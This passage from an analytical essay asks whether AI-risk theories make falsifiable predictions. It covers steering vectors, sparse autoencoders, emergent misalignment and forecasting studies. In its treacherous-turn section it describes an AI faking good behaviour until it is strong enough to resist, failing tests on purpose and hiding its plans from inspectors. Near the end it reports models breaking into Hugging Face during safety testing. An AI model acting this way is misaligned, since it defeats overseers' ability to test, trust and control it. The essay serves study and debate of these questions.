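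Another result was weaker than Turner expected. The team thought that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer of the network did little except record where the cheese was. If so, replacing their activity with activity from another maze should hardly matter as long as the cheese was in the same place in both. The replacement changed the mouse's action probabilities by 0.88% on average when the cheese was in the same place, and by 1.26% when its location was random. For 11 other channels, the changes were 0.60% and 0.54% respectively. Location clearly made more difference to the chosen channels, but when it was the same, replacing their activity should not have changed behaviour more than replacing that of the others. The team's explanation was that it had probably picked unusually influential channels, and it offered a little evidence for this.

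A reader of the questionnaire had asked whether the team wrote down what it would expect if each assumption were false. Those predictions would have made misses like these harder to explain away.

### The steering results that Turner says he predicted

The project's most influential result was a way to change the mouse's behaviour without further training. The team ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and recorded the activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to its output. Subtracting the activations without cheese from those with cheese gave a "cheese vector" of 32,768 numbers. When the team subtracted this vector from the network's activations at every step, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese.

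After seeing this succeed in only a few mazes, Turner estimated a 60% chance that similar vectors could quickly change a language model's values. On 4 March 2023 he lowered this to 35% because other vectors had failed in the maze, and on 9 March he raised it to 65% after seeing further results and learning of related work. The team published all three numbers in its post two days later.

He recorded more specific forecasts too. A colleague had objected that if the method was so general, the team should have found more than one vector for the maze. Turner agreed, and decided that he would be much more pessimistic if he couldn't find another within a day. He gave his first idea, a "top-right vector", a 30% chance of working, and adding it drew the mouse to that corner. Turner also avoided looking at how the cheese vector performed on the 14 other maze networks before giving an 80% chance that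 it would work on at least seven. It worked on 13, though one of these was ambiguous. In the remaining network, the mouse never went out of its way for cheese even without the vector.

These predictions are good in form. The forecast about 14 networks has a threshold and a probability, and he made it without seeing the data. For the prediction with a one-day deadline, he committed to losing confidence if he failed. Outsiders have to trust that he made both in advance, because he published them together with the results. He also guessed correctly that changing a single activation would move the mouse to a new target, but in his excitement he forgot to write the prediction down before checking.

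The questionnaire had asked whether the team could "easily" send the mouse to "a range of maze destinations" in at least 75% of mazes by editing a small share of the activations. Editing one activation in 32,768 often worked, but much less reliably away from the top right, and the question was worded too loosely for anyone to say whether the answer was yes. One reader had made a more precise forecast. He was 75% confident that the team would not find an edit that got the mouse to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes at least a third of the time. When he later asked for the figures, Turner had not measured them, and guessed about 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right.

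At the end of March, Turner invited readers to predict what would happen when the team tried the method on GPT-2, an early language model. He asked about vectors for truth-telling, love, accepting death and speaking French. The team would judge what counted as success. In May it reported that adding a vector for "Love" minus "Hate" turned abusive continuations of "I hate you because" into affectionate ones. It had failed to find a vector for French in an hour of trying by hand.

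A year later Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model that kept talking about the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had strengthened one of its internal features. Turner returned to the maze post to "claim the points" and called himself extremely prescient. He deserves credit for seeing early that steering would work in language models. But 60% was a moderate forecast, and he had cut it to 35% before raising it again.

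It is less clear how much credit shard theory deserves. Turner has said he would not have tried the project without it, but the team wrote that work on a "truth vector" in language models inspired the cheese vector. One commenter asked why the channels that track the cheese should count as part of a motivation, since they might only record a belief about where the cheese is. The team itself found that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Turner answered that motivations must be built out of simpler parts like these. That may be right, but someone who thinks the network has one goal would also expect it to ignore cheese it cannot see, so the subtraction result is about equally likely under both views.

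Turner's team had also speculated that researchers might one day simply "subtract out the deception", but thought this unlikely. Later work offers some support for the idea. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* reports that steering with a single honesty direction raised a model's honesty rate from 53.6% to 81.2% in a test where it was instructed to be dishonest, and also helped in three other settings. The paper also notes that two recent evaluations found prompting and fine-tuning more effective than steering.

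Turner reached a similar conclusion at Google DeepMind, where he worked on steering vectors to make the company's Gemini models more truthful. On one version of Gemini, a vector raised the score on a test of common misconceptions by 16%. On the next version, the vector scored 92.6%, but showing the model 256 example questions with their answers scored 95%. An apparent improvement on a separate test turned out to come from reversed answer labels. This failure led the team to end the project because they had compared their method with the obvious alternative, a comparison missing from the maze experiments.

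None of this tested shard theory's most important claims. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* lists several of them, including that developers can reliably shape an agent's final values by changing when they reward it. A commenter on the maze work thought the network was too weak for researchers to learn much from it about smarter agents. He predicted that as performance improved, a model of the mouse as a single-minded cheese-finder would become simpler and more accurate than shard theory. Researchers could test his prediction by training much stronger networks on the same mazes.

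### Sparse autoencoders and simple rivals

Anthropic found the Golden Gate Bridge feature with a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting a network's activity into readable parts. A language model represents each piece of text as a list of thousands of numbers, and any one of these numbers usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum:

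x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the original list, each d is a feature from a very large dictionary, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Training penalises the autoencoder for inaccurate sums and for using too many features at once, so nearly all the f values are zero. Researchers hoped the features with nonzero values would be the concepts the model itself uses.

Researchers can test that hope by trying to detect harmful requests. The standard tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the original numbers that they fit to labelled examples. A probe might rely on accidental patterns, such as the phrasing of the harmful examples. If a sparse autoencoder has found the model's own concept of harm, a detector built from a few of the autoencoder's features should work better than a probe on unfamiliar kinds of request.

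Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, reported the opposite in March 2025. The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. A single autoencoder feature could not fit the original examples well. A detector with about 20 features fit them well but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests.

The team tested an auxiliary assumption that it could have blamed for the result, that its autoencoders had been trained on the right sort of text. Training them on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team then announced that it would deprioritise basic research on sparse autoencoders, though it still considered them useful for some jobs, such as finding flaws in datasets.

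Other comparisons had similar results. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AXBENCH*, a large benchmark for steering language models, and found that even simple baselines did better than sparse autoencoders. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that different teams mapping the same model got different features, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

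The DeepMind test was risky, although the team had not published a numerical forecast. The probe took little compute and was well understood, and both methods had to do the same task, so failure was easy to recognise. In the maze experiment, by contrast, the maze team judged most of its own results, and no rival theory had made a definite prediction.

In December 2025, Nanda and his colleagues argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should try simple methods first and measure progress on proxy tasks, which they can score on today's models and which stand in for problems they expect to face later. For example, researchers might train a model to keep a secret and see which method uncovers it most reliably. A secret that a superhuman AI chose to keep might be much harder to find.

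One of two replies from people who still use sparse autoencoders is in the title of a 2025 paper by Kenny Peng and colleagues, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A probe needs labelled examples, so researchers can build one only for something they already know to look for. This reply narrows the original hope after a failure, but it also implies a new, testable prediction that autoencoders should find surprising features that researchers can then confirm in other ways.

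In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the goal of understanding networks completely. He argued that researchers were finding simpler and more faithful descriptions of how small parts of a network work, and that the approach was not dead, as some had claimed. Usefulness on current tasks is a poor test of his view, since he doesn't claim that partial understanding will already beat simple tools. His view could still be shown wrong if the descriptions stopped improving or did not extend to larger models.

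### Whether different minds find the same concepts

John Wentworth, who made the prediction about bacteria, has a broader theory, the natural abstraction hypothesis, that the world itself favours certain concepts, so very different minds will converge on them. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but a few quantities such as temperature and pressure summarise almost everything about it that matters far away. Any mind that needs to predict the gas's effects should therefore learn something like temperature. If human values also depend on natural concepts, an AI may already have the concepts its developers want to point it towards.

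In 2021, Wentworth proposed a way to test this hypothesis. Researchers would simulate a physical system in detail and calculate how much information about one part is relevant to distant parts. The hypothesis implies that this is a very small share of the information in the whole system, and that summaries of it match concepts people use. He also wanted to check whether different kinds of trained networks learn the same summaries. Ideally, researchers would have an instrument that measures the natural concepts in a simulation, as a thermometer measures temperature.

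This is a real test, but it had no deadline and no threshold for how small or similar the summaries should be. Wentworth has since worked mainly on the mathematics. He and David Lorell have tried to prove when two agents who model the same data must have concepts that can be translated into each other.

The best-known evidence came from people outside his agenda. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared the internal representations of many networks by checking whether they treat the same items as similar. For example, two networks agree more if both place a picture of a lemon close to pictures of oranges. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones resembled one another more. Better language models also resembled vision models more, even though they had learned from text and the vision models from images.

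Wentworth's hypothesis predicts this trend, but so do less ambitious explanations. The networks may agree because people took the pictures and wrote the text, and because developers build most networks in similar ways. The agreement between language and vision models was also modest, with a score that reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Huh and colleagues said they did not know whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

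A riskier prediction would be that networks trained on data that humans did not select, such as raw readings from scientific instruments, converge on the same concepts as networks trained on human text. Wentworth's agenda has had no failure comparable to DeepMind's, partly because nobody has said how much disagreement would count as a failure.

### A result that experts did not expect

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*. They had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers coding requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. In conversations that had nothing to do with code, the model then said that AIs should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice and praised Nazis. It gave such answers to selected questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

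The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned. Since the code was identical, the other model's misalignment seems to have come from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

Betley and colleagues found the effect while working on something else, so no agenda had predicted it. Before publishing, they gave other researchers a long list of possible experiments and outcomes, with the real results mixed in, and asked how surprising each one would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, particularly the praise for Hitler and the hostility to humans.

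A survey like this takes little effort and provides the record of prior expectations that the disputes about GPT-4 and alien drives lacked. Hiding the real result in a list also matters, because people who know a result is worth publishing will guess that something strange happened. Turner had the same worry in the maze project and asked readers not to treat the announcement itself as evidence.

Yudkowsky said that he would not have predicted the result and that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. He thought it suggested that good behaviours were becoming tied together inside models, so that damaging one damaged the others. His admission that he would not have predicted the result makes it easy to see that it should lend his theory very little support.

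The result did lead to theories that made testable predictions. One was that bad training examples strengthen a villainous character that the model has already learned from human writing. If so, researchers should be able to find the character inside the model, and suppressing it should reduce the misbehaviour. OpenAI researchers confirmed both predictions in June 2025. They used a sparse autoencoder to find a "toxic persona" feature that controlled much of the effect, and a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore the model's alignment. Nobody had known to build a probe for this feature, so finding it is the kind of success that Peng and colleagues' reply implied.

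## Dangers that might show no early sign

The researchers who studied mazes, harmful requests and insecure code could each check whether a model showed what they were looking for. A threat model could be correct and still predict nothing that researchers can check this way. A capable AI might hide its aims. The danger might require abilities that no current model has, or developers might build dangerous AI quite differently from today's models. The most important failure might also kill the people who would have learned from it.

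These arguments explain away different results, though people often merge them into a general claim that current models don't count. Good behaviour is suspect if a model is clever enough to fake it, and harmlessness is unsurprising if a model is too weak to do harm. Using both arguments for the same model protects the theory against every result, even though a model too weak to fool its testers can't be hiding anything from them. Anyone who relies on one of these arguments should therefore say what it still predicts, or else Mechanize's charge of functional unfalsifiability is fair.

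### A capable AI could hide its aims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose developers keep a new AI in a closed test environment and release it only after it has behaved well for a long time. An AI with unfriendly goals might work out that good behaviour is the quickest way to get released. It would behave well until it was "strong enough that human opposition is ineffectual". Bostrom calls the end of this good behaviour the treacherous turn. The AI might also fail difficult tests on purpose so that its capabilities don't worry anyone, and it might adjust its thinking if it suspected that programmers were inspecting its internal workings.

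If Bostrom is right, passing a safety test is almost no evidence that an AI is friendly, because an unfriendly AI trying to get released would be about as likely to pass.

The legal scholar John Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares this reasoning with an argument in the philosophy of religion. Some atheists argue that a good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it. William Rowe gives the example of a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody around to see it. He argues that the deer's suffering doesn't seem to serve any greater good, so it probably doesn't, which is evidence against God. Sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons beyond human understanding, so people can't conclude that suffering is probably pointless just because it seems pointless. Bostrom similarly appeals to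 a mind far greater than a human one when he denies that an AI that seems friendly is probably friendly.

Critics of sceptical theism say that it leads to moral paralysis. If you find a child tied to a tree and bleeding, you should obviously help, but a consistent sceptical theist has to admit that the suffering might serve a greater good, and so can't be sure that helping is right. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn creates a similar problem, though only for beliefs about AI. If AIs can pretend to be stupid, then perhaps IBM's Watson, a program that competed on a quiz show, was already superintelligent and waiting to reveal it.

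He draws two opposite conclusions and does not choose between them. The first is that the treacherous turn leads to absurd beliefs, so people should revise or abandon the idea. On this view, the idea resembles David Hume's point that past sunrises can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, which is logically correct but which everyone sensibly ignores. The second is that Bostrom is right, so people should worry even more than Bostrom does and shut down AI research.

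To pretend to be stupid, an AI must know that people are testing it and want something it can get only after the test. It must also predict how the testers would react to the truth, and keep its plan out of anything they can read. Watson could do none of this. Every AI developer starts with systems that can't deceive anyone, whereas sceptical theists think God is always beyond human understanding. A believer in the treacherous turn can therefore say which abilities would make her stop trusting good behaviour. Until a model has them, she should accept its good behaviour as evidence about its present motives.

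The argument also implies an order of events. Bostrom describes a brief moment, the "conception of deception", when an AI has realised that it should hide its aims but has not yet hidden that it knows this. He warns that it might cover its tracks quickly. But developers train many models, and the first ones to attempt deception will probably be bad at it. Someone who accepts the argument could therefore predict that models will recognise tests before they can exploit them, and will plan deception in writing before they can plan it without writing it down. After that, testers should catch deception less often with each generation, even though other evidence, such as incidents after release, shows that it continues.

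In 2015, Danaher wrote that nobody had been watching for AI systems to conceive of deception. People now are, and in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than they had expected. Someone who believes in the treacherous turn should expect this, but it is only modest evidence for that view, because an optimist might also expect more capable models to be harder to monitor, and a model that could hide something may have nothing to hide.

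A more direct test could use the o3 study's method of training copies of a model on opposite beliefs. One copy would learn that its developers restrict any model that scores well on a test of dangerous skills, and the other that they restrict any model that scores badly. If capable models hide their abilities, the first copy should score lower, and the gap should grow with each generation. If no gap appears in models that clearly understand the documents and can predict what the developers would do, someone who believes models hide their abilities could still answer that the models recognised this experiment as a test too. But that answer could be given to any result, and Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism would then be fair.

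### The danger could need abilities that are still missing

Some dangers appear only above a threshold. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The ratio k is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction dies out when k is below 1, but when k is above 1 it grows until something stops it. Someone watching only for explosions would see no difference between a k of 0.5 and a k of 0.99.

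AI might be similar. Suppose an AI can take over only if it can plan months ahead, understand its own situation and manage without human help. An AI that lacks any one of these abilities might be harmless, so a large takeover might come without smaller ones before it.

The physicists had a better sign to watch than explosions. If a source releases a neutron into a pile of uranium with k below 1, the total number of neutrons that result is:

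1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

This gives 2 neutrons when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. As Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942, it used neutron counts to predict when the reaction would sustain itself. Alignment researchers have no quantity as good as k, because no accepted theory tells them how abilities combine to make an AI dangerous. But anyone who says a danger requires certain abilities has named things to measure, and can usually say something about the order in which they should appear.

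A language model produces each small piece of text in a single run through the network, called a forward pass. In the comments on Thane Ruthenis's *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023), two readers disagreed about how likely models are to become able to automate AI research before they can do much planning within a forward pass. One gave this about a 15% chance, and argued that such models would have to write their plans down where people could read them, so most threat models that involve secret scheming would not apply. The other thought it much more likely, partly because designs that are efficient to train tend to be limited in what they can compute in one pass, while writing out intermediate steps makes them more powerful.

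Ruthenis did not believe a system could automate all research without being able to reason about how to reach a goal. The first commenter agreed, but said the system could do this reasoning in writing. They could test their disagreement well before anyone builds superhuman AI. They would need to agree on what counts as planning, perhaps solving unfamiliar puzzles that take ten dependent steps, and then see whether models can do it silently before models take over most AI research or only afterward. If silent planning comes first, threat models involving secret scheming become more plausible. If it comes much later, developers may have a period when capable AI is easy to monitor.

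A missing ability might also arrive suddenly. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* (2025), a post apparently also by Ruthenis, describes language models as sleepwalking, because they match a problem to similar ones from their training instead of looking at the problem itself. The evidence is that each new model still got some simple trick riddles wrong, often repeating its mistake when asked to think again. The post gives a 10% chance that language models will soon "wake up", in which case a whole class of such failures would disappear abruptly.

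That sign is visible but may come too late. According to the post, existing methods of controlling AI will break when models wake, so the riddles would reveal the danger only as it arrived. The prediction is still useful for judging the theory. If these failures fade gradually over several generations, either the models are waking slowly, which the post did not predict, or the failures were never evidence that they were asleep.

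Other proposed signs have the same problem. When Ruthenis published a more detailed forecast in 2025, a reader asked what observations would change his mind. Another complained that his answers, such as a model that completes a Pokémon game on its first attempt, described something that would already be practically AGI. Someone else defended him, arguing that narrow programs had managed chess and conversation, which people once thought required general intelligence, so only tests close to AGI were left. The defender admitted that, unfortunately, nobody might be able to tell that AGI was imminent until the last moment.

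The defence is reasonable for someone who wants proof of general intelligence. But several imperfect signs that usually come before the danger are enough for a warning. If a threat model lists five necessary abilities, its supporters can say which they expect first.

### Dangerous AI could be built differently

Ruthenis's essay starts with humans, the only known systems that pursue long-term goals across the whole world, plot against one another in secret, and sometimes try to exterminate people whose values differ slightly from their own. In his view, the classic arguments for AI catastrophe were always about systems like this, only more powerful. By 2023, optimists were arguing that language models contained no hidden planner and that their training could never produce one. Ruthenis agreed, but he concluded that language models were not on the way to AGI, not that AGI would be safe. He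 wrote that studying how gorillas' brains work would not teach you much about winning a debate on moral philosophy with a human.

He described how this could go wrong. An optimist correctly concludes that current AIs are safe and continues to improve them. She notices a limitation and removes it with a small change to the design. She doesn't realise that the limitation was also what made the AI safe, and still thinks of the new system as a language model with a minor adjustment.

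Several commenters thought Ruthenis had overstated his case. One said that the lack of a catastrophe from ordinary chatbots was weak evidence about more powerful systems, but that careful experiments, such as those on models trained to misbehave, could provide much stronger evidence. Ruthenis conceded that he might have gone too far in wanting a catchy title, though he mostly stood by it. He also accepted that researchers can learn something from present models about how training shapes a network.

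One of shard theory's developers objected to Ruthenis's comparison with humans, arguing that one could just as well observe that people tend to care about one another and have not destroyed the world. The critic said that to choose between these lessons, Ruthenis would need to identify a mechanism that humans and future AIs share, and show that it causes the behaviour he fears. Ruthenis replied that both sides were generalising from an example that might not apply, humans in his case and language models in his critic's. He thought nobody could settle the matter without an AGI to study or a formal theory of how one would think.

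This fairly describes the uncertainty, but it does not support the title of his essay. If nobody knows whether AGI will resemble language models, evidence about language models might be relevant, and people should give it some weight.

### Ruthenis's forecast and the mathematics of 2026

Ruthenis also predicted in the essay that anyone who kept the training methods of 2023 could make language models a thousand times larger without giving them agency or ending the world. He thought the properties that made the models safe also limited their abilities, so they would not make "stellar scientific discoveries where they autonomously invent whole new fields or revolutionize technology". A great discovery by a language model would therefore be evidence against his theory, because it would suggest that the limit did not exist.

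AI then became very good at mathematics. By the start of 2026, mathematicians' shock at its abilities had turned into something more like wonder, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). That summer, OpenAI gave an unreleased model ten problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. The model solved them for less than $2,000 each, though Willison's blog post *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had failed to solve. In September, Willison's blog post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had resolved whether the equations for flowing fluids always have smooth solutions, a famous question that had carried a $1 million prize since 2000.

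Resolving the Navier–Stokes problem is a stellar scientific discovery by any ordinary standard, but it does not show that a model can invent a whole new field, because people had already posed the question. Ruthenis did not say in 2023 whether a major discovery would be enough to refute his prediction, or whether the AI would also have to found a field or transform technology. The prediction is false on the first reading and still open on the second.

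His March 2025 forecast, *A Bear Case*, was more specific. He expected reinforcement learning to help language models mainly where answers are easy to check, and did not expect even much longer reasoning to lead to maths "being solved". He added that solving it might invalidate the rest of his predictions. The results of 2026 are much closer to solving mathematics than he seemed to expect, though they don't amount to solving all of it.

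By October 2025, his view of mathematics appeared to have changed. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* argues that language models could basically automate formal mathematics without being AGIs. People can keep only about seven ideas in mind at once and have one lifetime to learn. A model can work with far more material and recall obscure theorems, so it may be able to combine known results to prove what a person could prove only by inventing a new concept. He thinks models could learn to check extremely well whether one formal statement follows from another, but he distinguishes this from inventing something like probability theory.

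This change came before the discoveries of 2026, so it was not made to explain them away. But it did make the theory harder to falsify. In March, a dramatic success in mathematics would have counted heavily against the theory, but by October it was compatible with every scenario in the post. The post still gave an 80% probability to scenarios in which language models turn out to be rather limited. In the main one, they cannot complete any task both autonomously and reliably, and cannot automate research on language models. Those claims are easier to test than whether an AI has invented a field.

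The claim that language models have no real agency is hard to reconcile with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. The models acted autonomously, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). This one breach does not show that models are reliable.

Ruthenis could reply that these systems belong to a new paradigm. His 2023 promise of safety applied to the training methods of the time, and developers have since added long written reasoning and much more reinforcement learning. He also warned that whoever broke the limit on capability would break the limit on risk. On this reading, models that solve famous problems and break into another company's computers fit his prediction.

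His own forecast makes this defence difficult. *A Bear Case* discusses both reinforcement learning and long reasoning under the heading "The Current Paradigm", and predicts that neither will be enough for AGI. It also predicts that once somebody finds a different approach, everyone will by default die in less than a year. Models that reason at length before answering appeared in 2024, so if they were the different approach, that year ended in 2025. He could say instead that a more recent, unpublished change to the models was the decisive one, but he would have to name it, and the one-year prediction would then apply to it. He does not appear to have said publicly how the results of 2026 affect his view.

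If he was right that the limits on capability and risk are the same, then models that have passed one have also passed the other, and they are now among the dangerous systems he wanted people to study. If he was wrong and the limits are separate, then we can't infer that a model is safe from its lack of great discoveries, and he needs another reason to think the AIs of 2023 were so different from dangerous ones. Either way, it is now harder to maintain that current AIs provide almost no data. Optimists should not find this very comforting, because in the first case the danger is already here.

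### A design that stays unimpressive until the end

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that language models will never scale to superintelligence and that something more like the human brain will. His argument does not depend on Ruthenis's views about discovery. His main evidence is that the brain's basic design must be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet people invented computers and rockets, which evolution did not prepare the brain for. Nobody knows how the brain's learning algorithm works. Byrnes expects that someone will eventually find out, and that a single gaming graphics card will then be enough to train an AI as capable as a person.

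Byrnes also explains why a brain-like AI would give little warning. A language model learns by imitating human writing, so it becomes useful quickly. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned board games without copying human players. AlphaZero needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human, and very little more to go far beyond it. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would similarly seem irrelevant until it was zero to two years from superintelligence, and that getting from there to superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of research. For nearly all of its development, it would be much less impressive than a chatbot. Tests of chatbots would not reveal its dangers, and it might not go on sale before it became superintelligent.

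If Byrnes is right, people should expect no early signs in commercial models. But critics question whether the change would be so abrupt. One commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* said that many of the usual arguments for gradual progress apply to any design, and that Byrnes had not answered them convincingly. One such argument is that people would have an incomplete version of the new AI before they had a complete one. Byrnes replies that gradual progress needs a bottleneck that takes years to overcome but doesn't stop the AI from being impressive in the meantime, and he can't think of one.

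A commenter on *A Bear Case* compared Ruthenis's similar prediction with the last major change in design, when transformers replaced an older kind of network, the LSTM, in most language models. The commenter estimated that this changed the rate of improvement by less than a factor of two. For a new design to lead to a takeover within a year, after about eight years without much progress, the rate would have to rise roughly eightfold. Ruthenis answered that performance can improve smoothly even when the design changes abruptly. The car was a new design rather than an improved horse, but early cars were only slightly better than horses, because people adopt a new technology as soon as it beats the old one.

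His answer implies that people might see the new AI's capabilities coming, but it also explains why that might not be enough. Developers could see test scores change smoothly while their methods for controlling AI stopped working, because those methods depend on what happens inside the system.

Even a major change of design might not take long. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a certain time should last about as long again. If a design has been dominant for a years, one version of the rule gives this probability that another will replace it within t more years:

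t / (a + t)

Transformers are nine years old, so there is a 50% chance of an equally important new design within nine years and a 25% chance within three. This is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the need for a new design is not a good reason to relax. The essay also predicts that the new design will start at the level of capability where language models stall and improve at the same rate. If so, today's trends will still help predict AI's capabilities, even if studying today's models teaches us little about the new AI's goals.

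Byrnes considered the objection that language models might discover the new design themselves. He expected them to remain useful research tools, like search engines and programming software. The mathematical results of 2026, particularly the one on the Navier–Stokes problem, make the comparison with search engines look wrong and make it more likely that AI will help find the new design. They do not affect his main warning, which is about what happens after someone finds it.

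His view still implies predictions about current systems. He expects that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. In 2025 he wrote that people would find out fairly soon whether language models could reach superintelligence. He gave no date, but a supporter could set one.

Byrnes has also said that his argument for expecting ruthless AI applies only imperfectly to today's language models, and even less to earlier ones. If the reason is that models now learn less by imitation and more by pursuing rewards, he could predict that, of two equally capable models, the one trained less by imitation will more often deceive or harm people to reach a goal. Researchers could check this prediction, and they could also study small brain-like systems now. One reader hoped that such systems would learn badly before they learned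 well, which would give people some warning.

### The decisive failure could leave nobody to learn from it

Engineers usually make things safe by building them, seeing what breaks and fixing it. In a 2022 essay, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth argues that AI is most likely to kill everyone in worlds where this process doesn't work, because people can probably fix the problems they are able to see and survive. Success on those problems is therefore weak evidence that people can solve the ones they can't see or wouldn't survive. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that however many tests a theory of alignment has passed on weaker AIs, it has to work the first time an AI is able to kill everyone, because nobody will be left to correct it if it fails.

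This argument applies even if the AI is hiding nothing. A bank clerk who has worked honestly for years but has never known the combination to the safe may have no secret plan to steal. His record is still limited evidence of what he would do if he could empty the safe and escape. Likewise, a weak AI may have no view about taking over the world, because it has never had the option.

The argument is a good reason to doubt that any series of tests can prove a method safe, but it does not justify making no predictions. Earlier failures may be visible even if the last one would be fatal, and someone who expects alignment methods to fail on superhuman AI can usually say how they should begin to fail on weaker systems.

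The main reply is that capability grows in stages, and people can study each stage before the next. The developer of shard theory who had criticised Ruthenis put the chance of a huge catastrophe at only 5–15%, expecting that companies and society would deal with problems as they came up and that the solutions would carry over fairly well to the next stage. The Hugging Face breach gives this reply some support because, as Axios notes, it shows that some of the riskiest behaviour can emerge before a model's release, when people can still study it. But the same article reports that some testers are getting far less time to examine models. This weakens the reply, since stages help only if developers wait long enough to learn from them.

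Byrnes doubts that stages would help much even then. He imagines mediocre AGIs spreading across the world for several years, followed by genius-level AIs, and then by the equivalent of a million very fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. He argues that at least one of these steps would be so large that the new AI could crush everything that came before.

Whether Byrnes is right depends on how many steps there are. Suppose the last AI is a million times as powerful as the first, by some measure. If there are three steps, at least one must multiply power by 100 or more, since 100 × 100 × 100 is a million. If there are 20, no step has to more than double it. Byrnes expects few steps because he thinks a small group with cheap hardware could go from an unimpressive AI to superintelligence in two years or less. If dangerous AI instead needs enormous data centres, there will probably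 be more steps, and governments will find it easier to insist on a pause between them.

Carlsmith has suggested avoiding the problem by making sure no AI is ever in a position to kill everyone. Alignment methods would then never face a single decisive test. Byrnes agrees that creating such an AI would be terrifying, but can't see how to prevent it if tens of thousands of people and organisations can train one. His objection also relies on his estimate of how little computing power the training would take, so people who reject that estimate have much less reason to accept the objection.

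The two sides can test part of their disagreement on the next few generations of models. Before each one, a developer could settle on a safety method and forecast how much misbehaviour will remain when the method is first applied, with no adjustments. If capability grows in stages from which people can learn what they need to know, these forecasts should be accurate even when a new model is a large improvement on the last. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, methods should often fail on their first use, particularly after a large improvement, even if developers can repair them afterwards. Developers would have to record the first attempt separately, because results for a finished model describe its behaviour after the repairs and so can't distinguish between these possibilities.

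## Whether near-term forecasts can settle long-term disagreements

A forecast can settle a dispute only if both sides agree beforehand on what each result would mean. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to look for such forecasts together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of the best questions they found would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

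### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

The 11 sceptics were two experts and nine superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions. All 11 had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the institute expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. It defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

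Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, mostly questions that would resolve by 2030. Participants and staff proposed about 250 ideas. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each and four that they worked on for about an hour each. For every question, participants estimated the likelihood of a yes and the likelihood of a catastrophe after a yes. The institute then calculated the implied likelihood of a catastrophe after a no.

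The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate itself contributed little to even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they had changed their estimates because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected.

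Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Such projects also commonly convert few people. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents, found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

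### Measuring what a question is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues needed a way to compare questions. A question is not very useful to someone who is already sure of the answer, or who would believe the same thing whatever the answer was. Their first measure, value of information (VOI), takes both into account. Let U be an existential catastrophe by 2100 and C a yes to the question:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not-C) × KL(P(U given not-C), P(U))

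KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability p is from an old one q:

KL(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

It is zero if the answer changes nothing, and it gives more weight to changes near 0% than simple subtraction would. The logarithms are to base 10.

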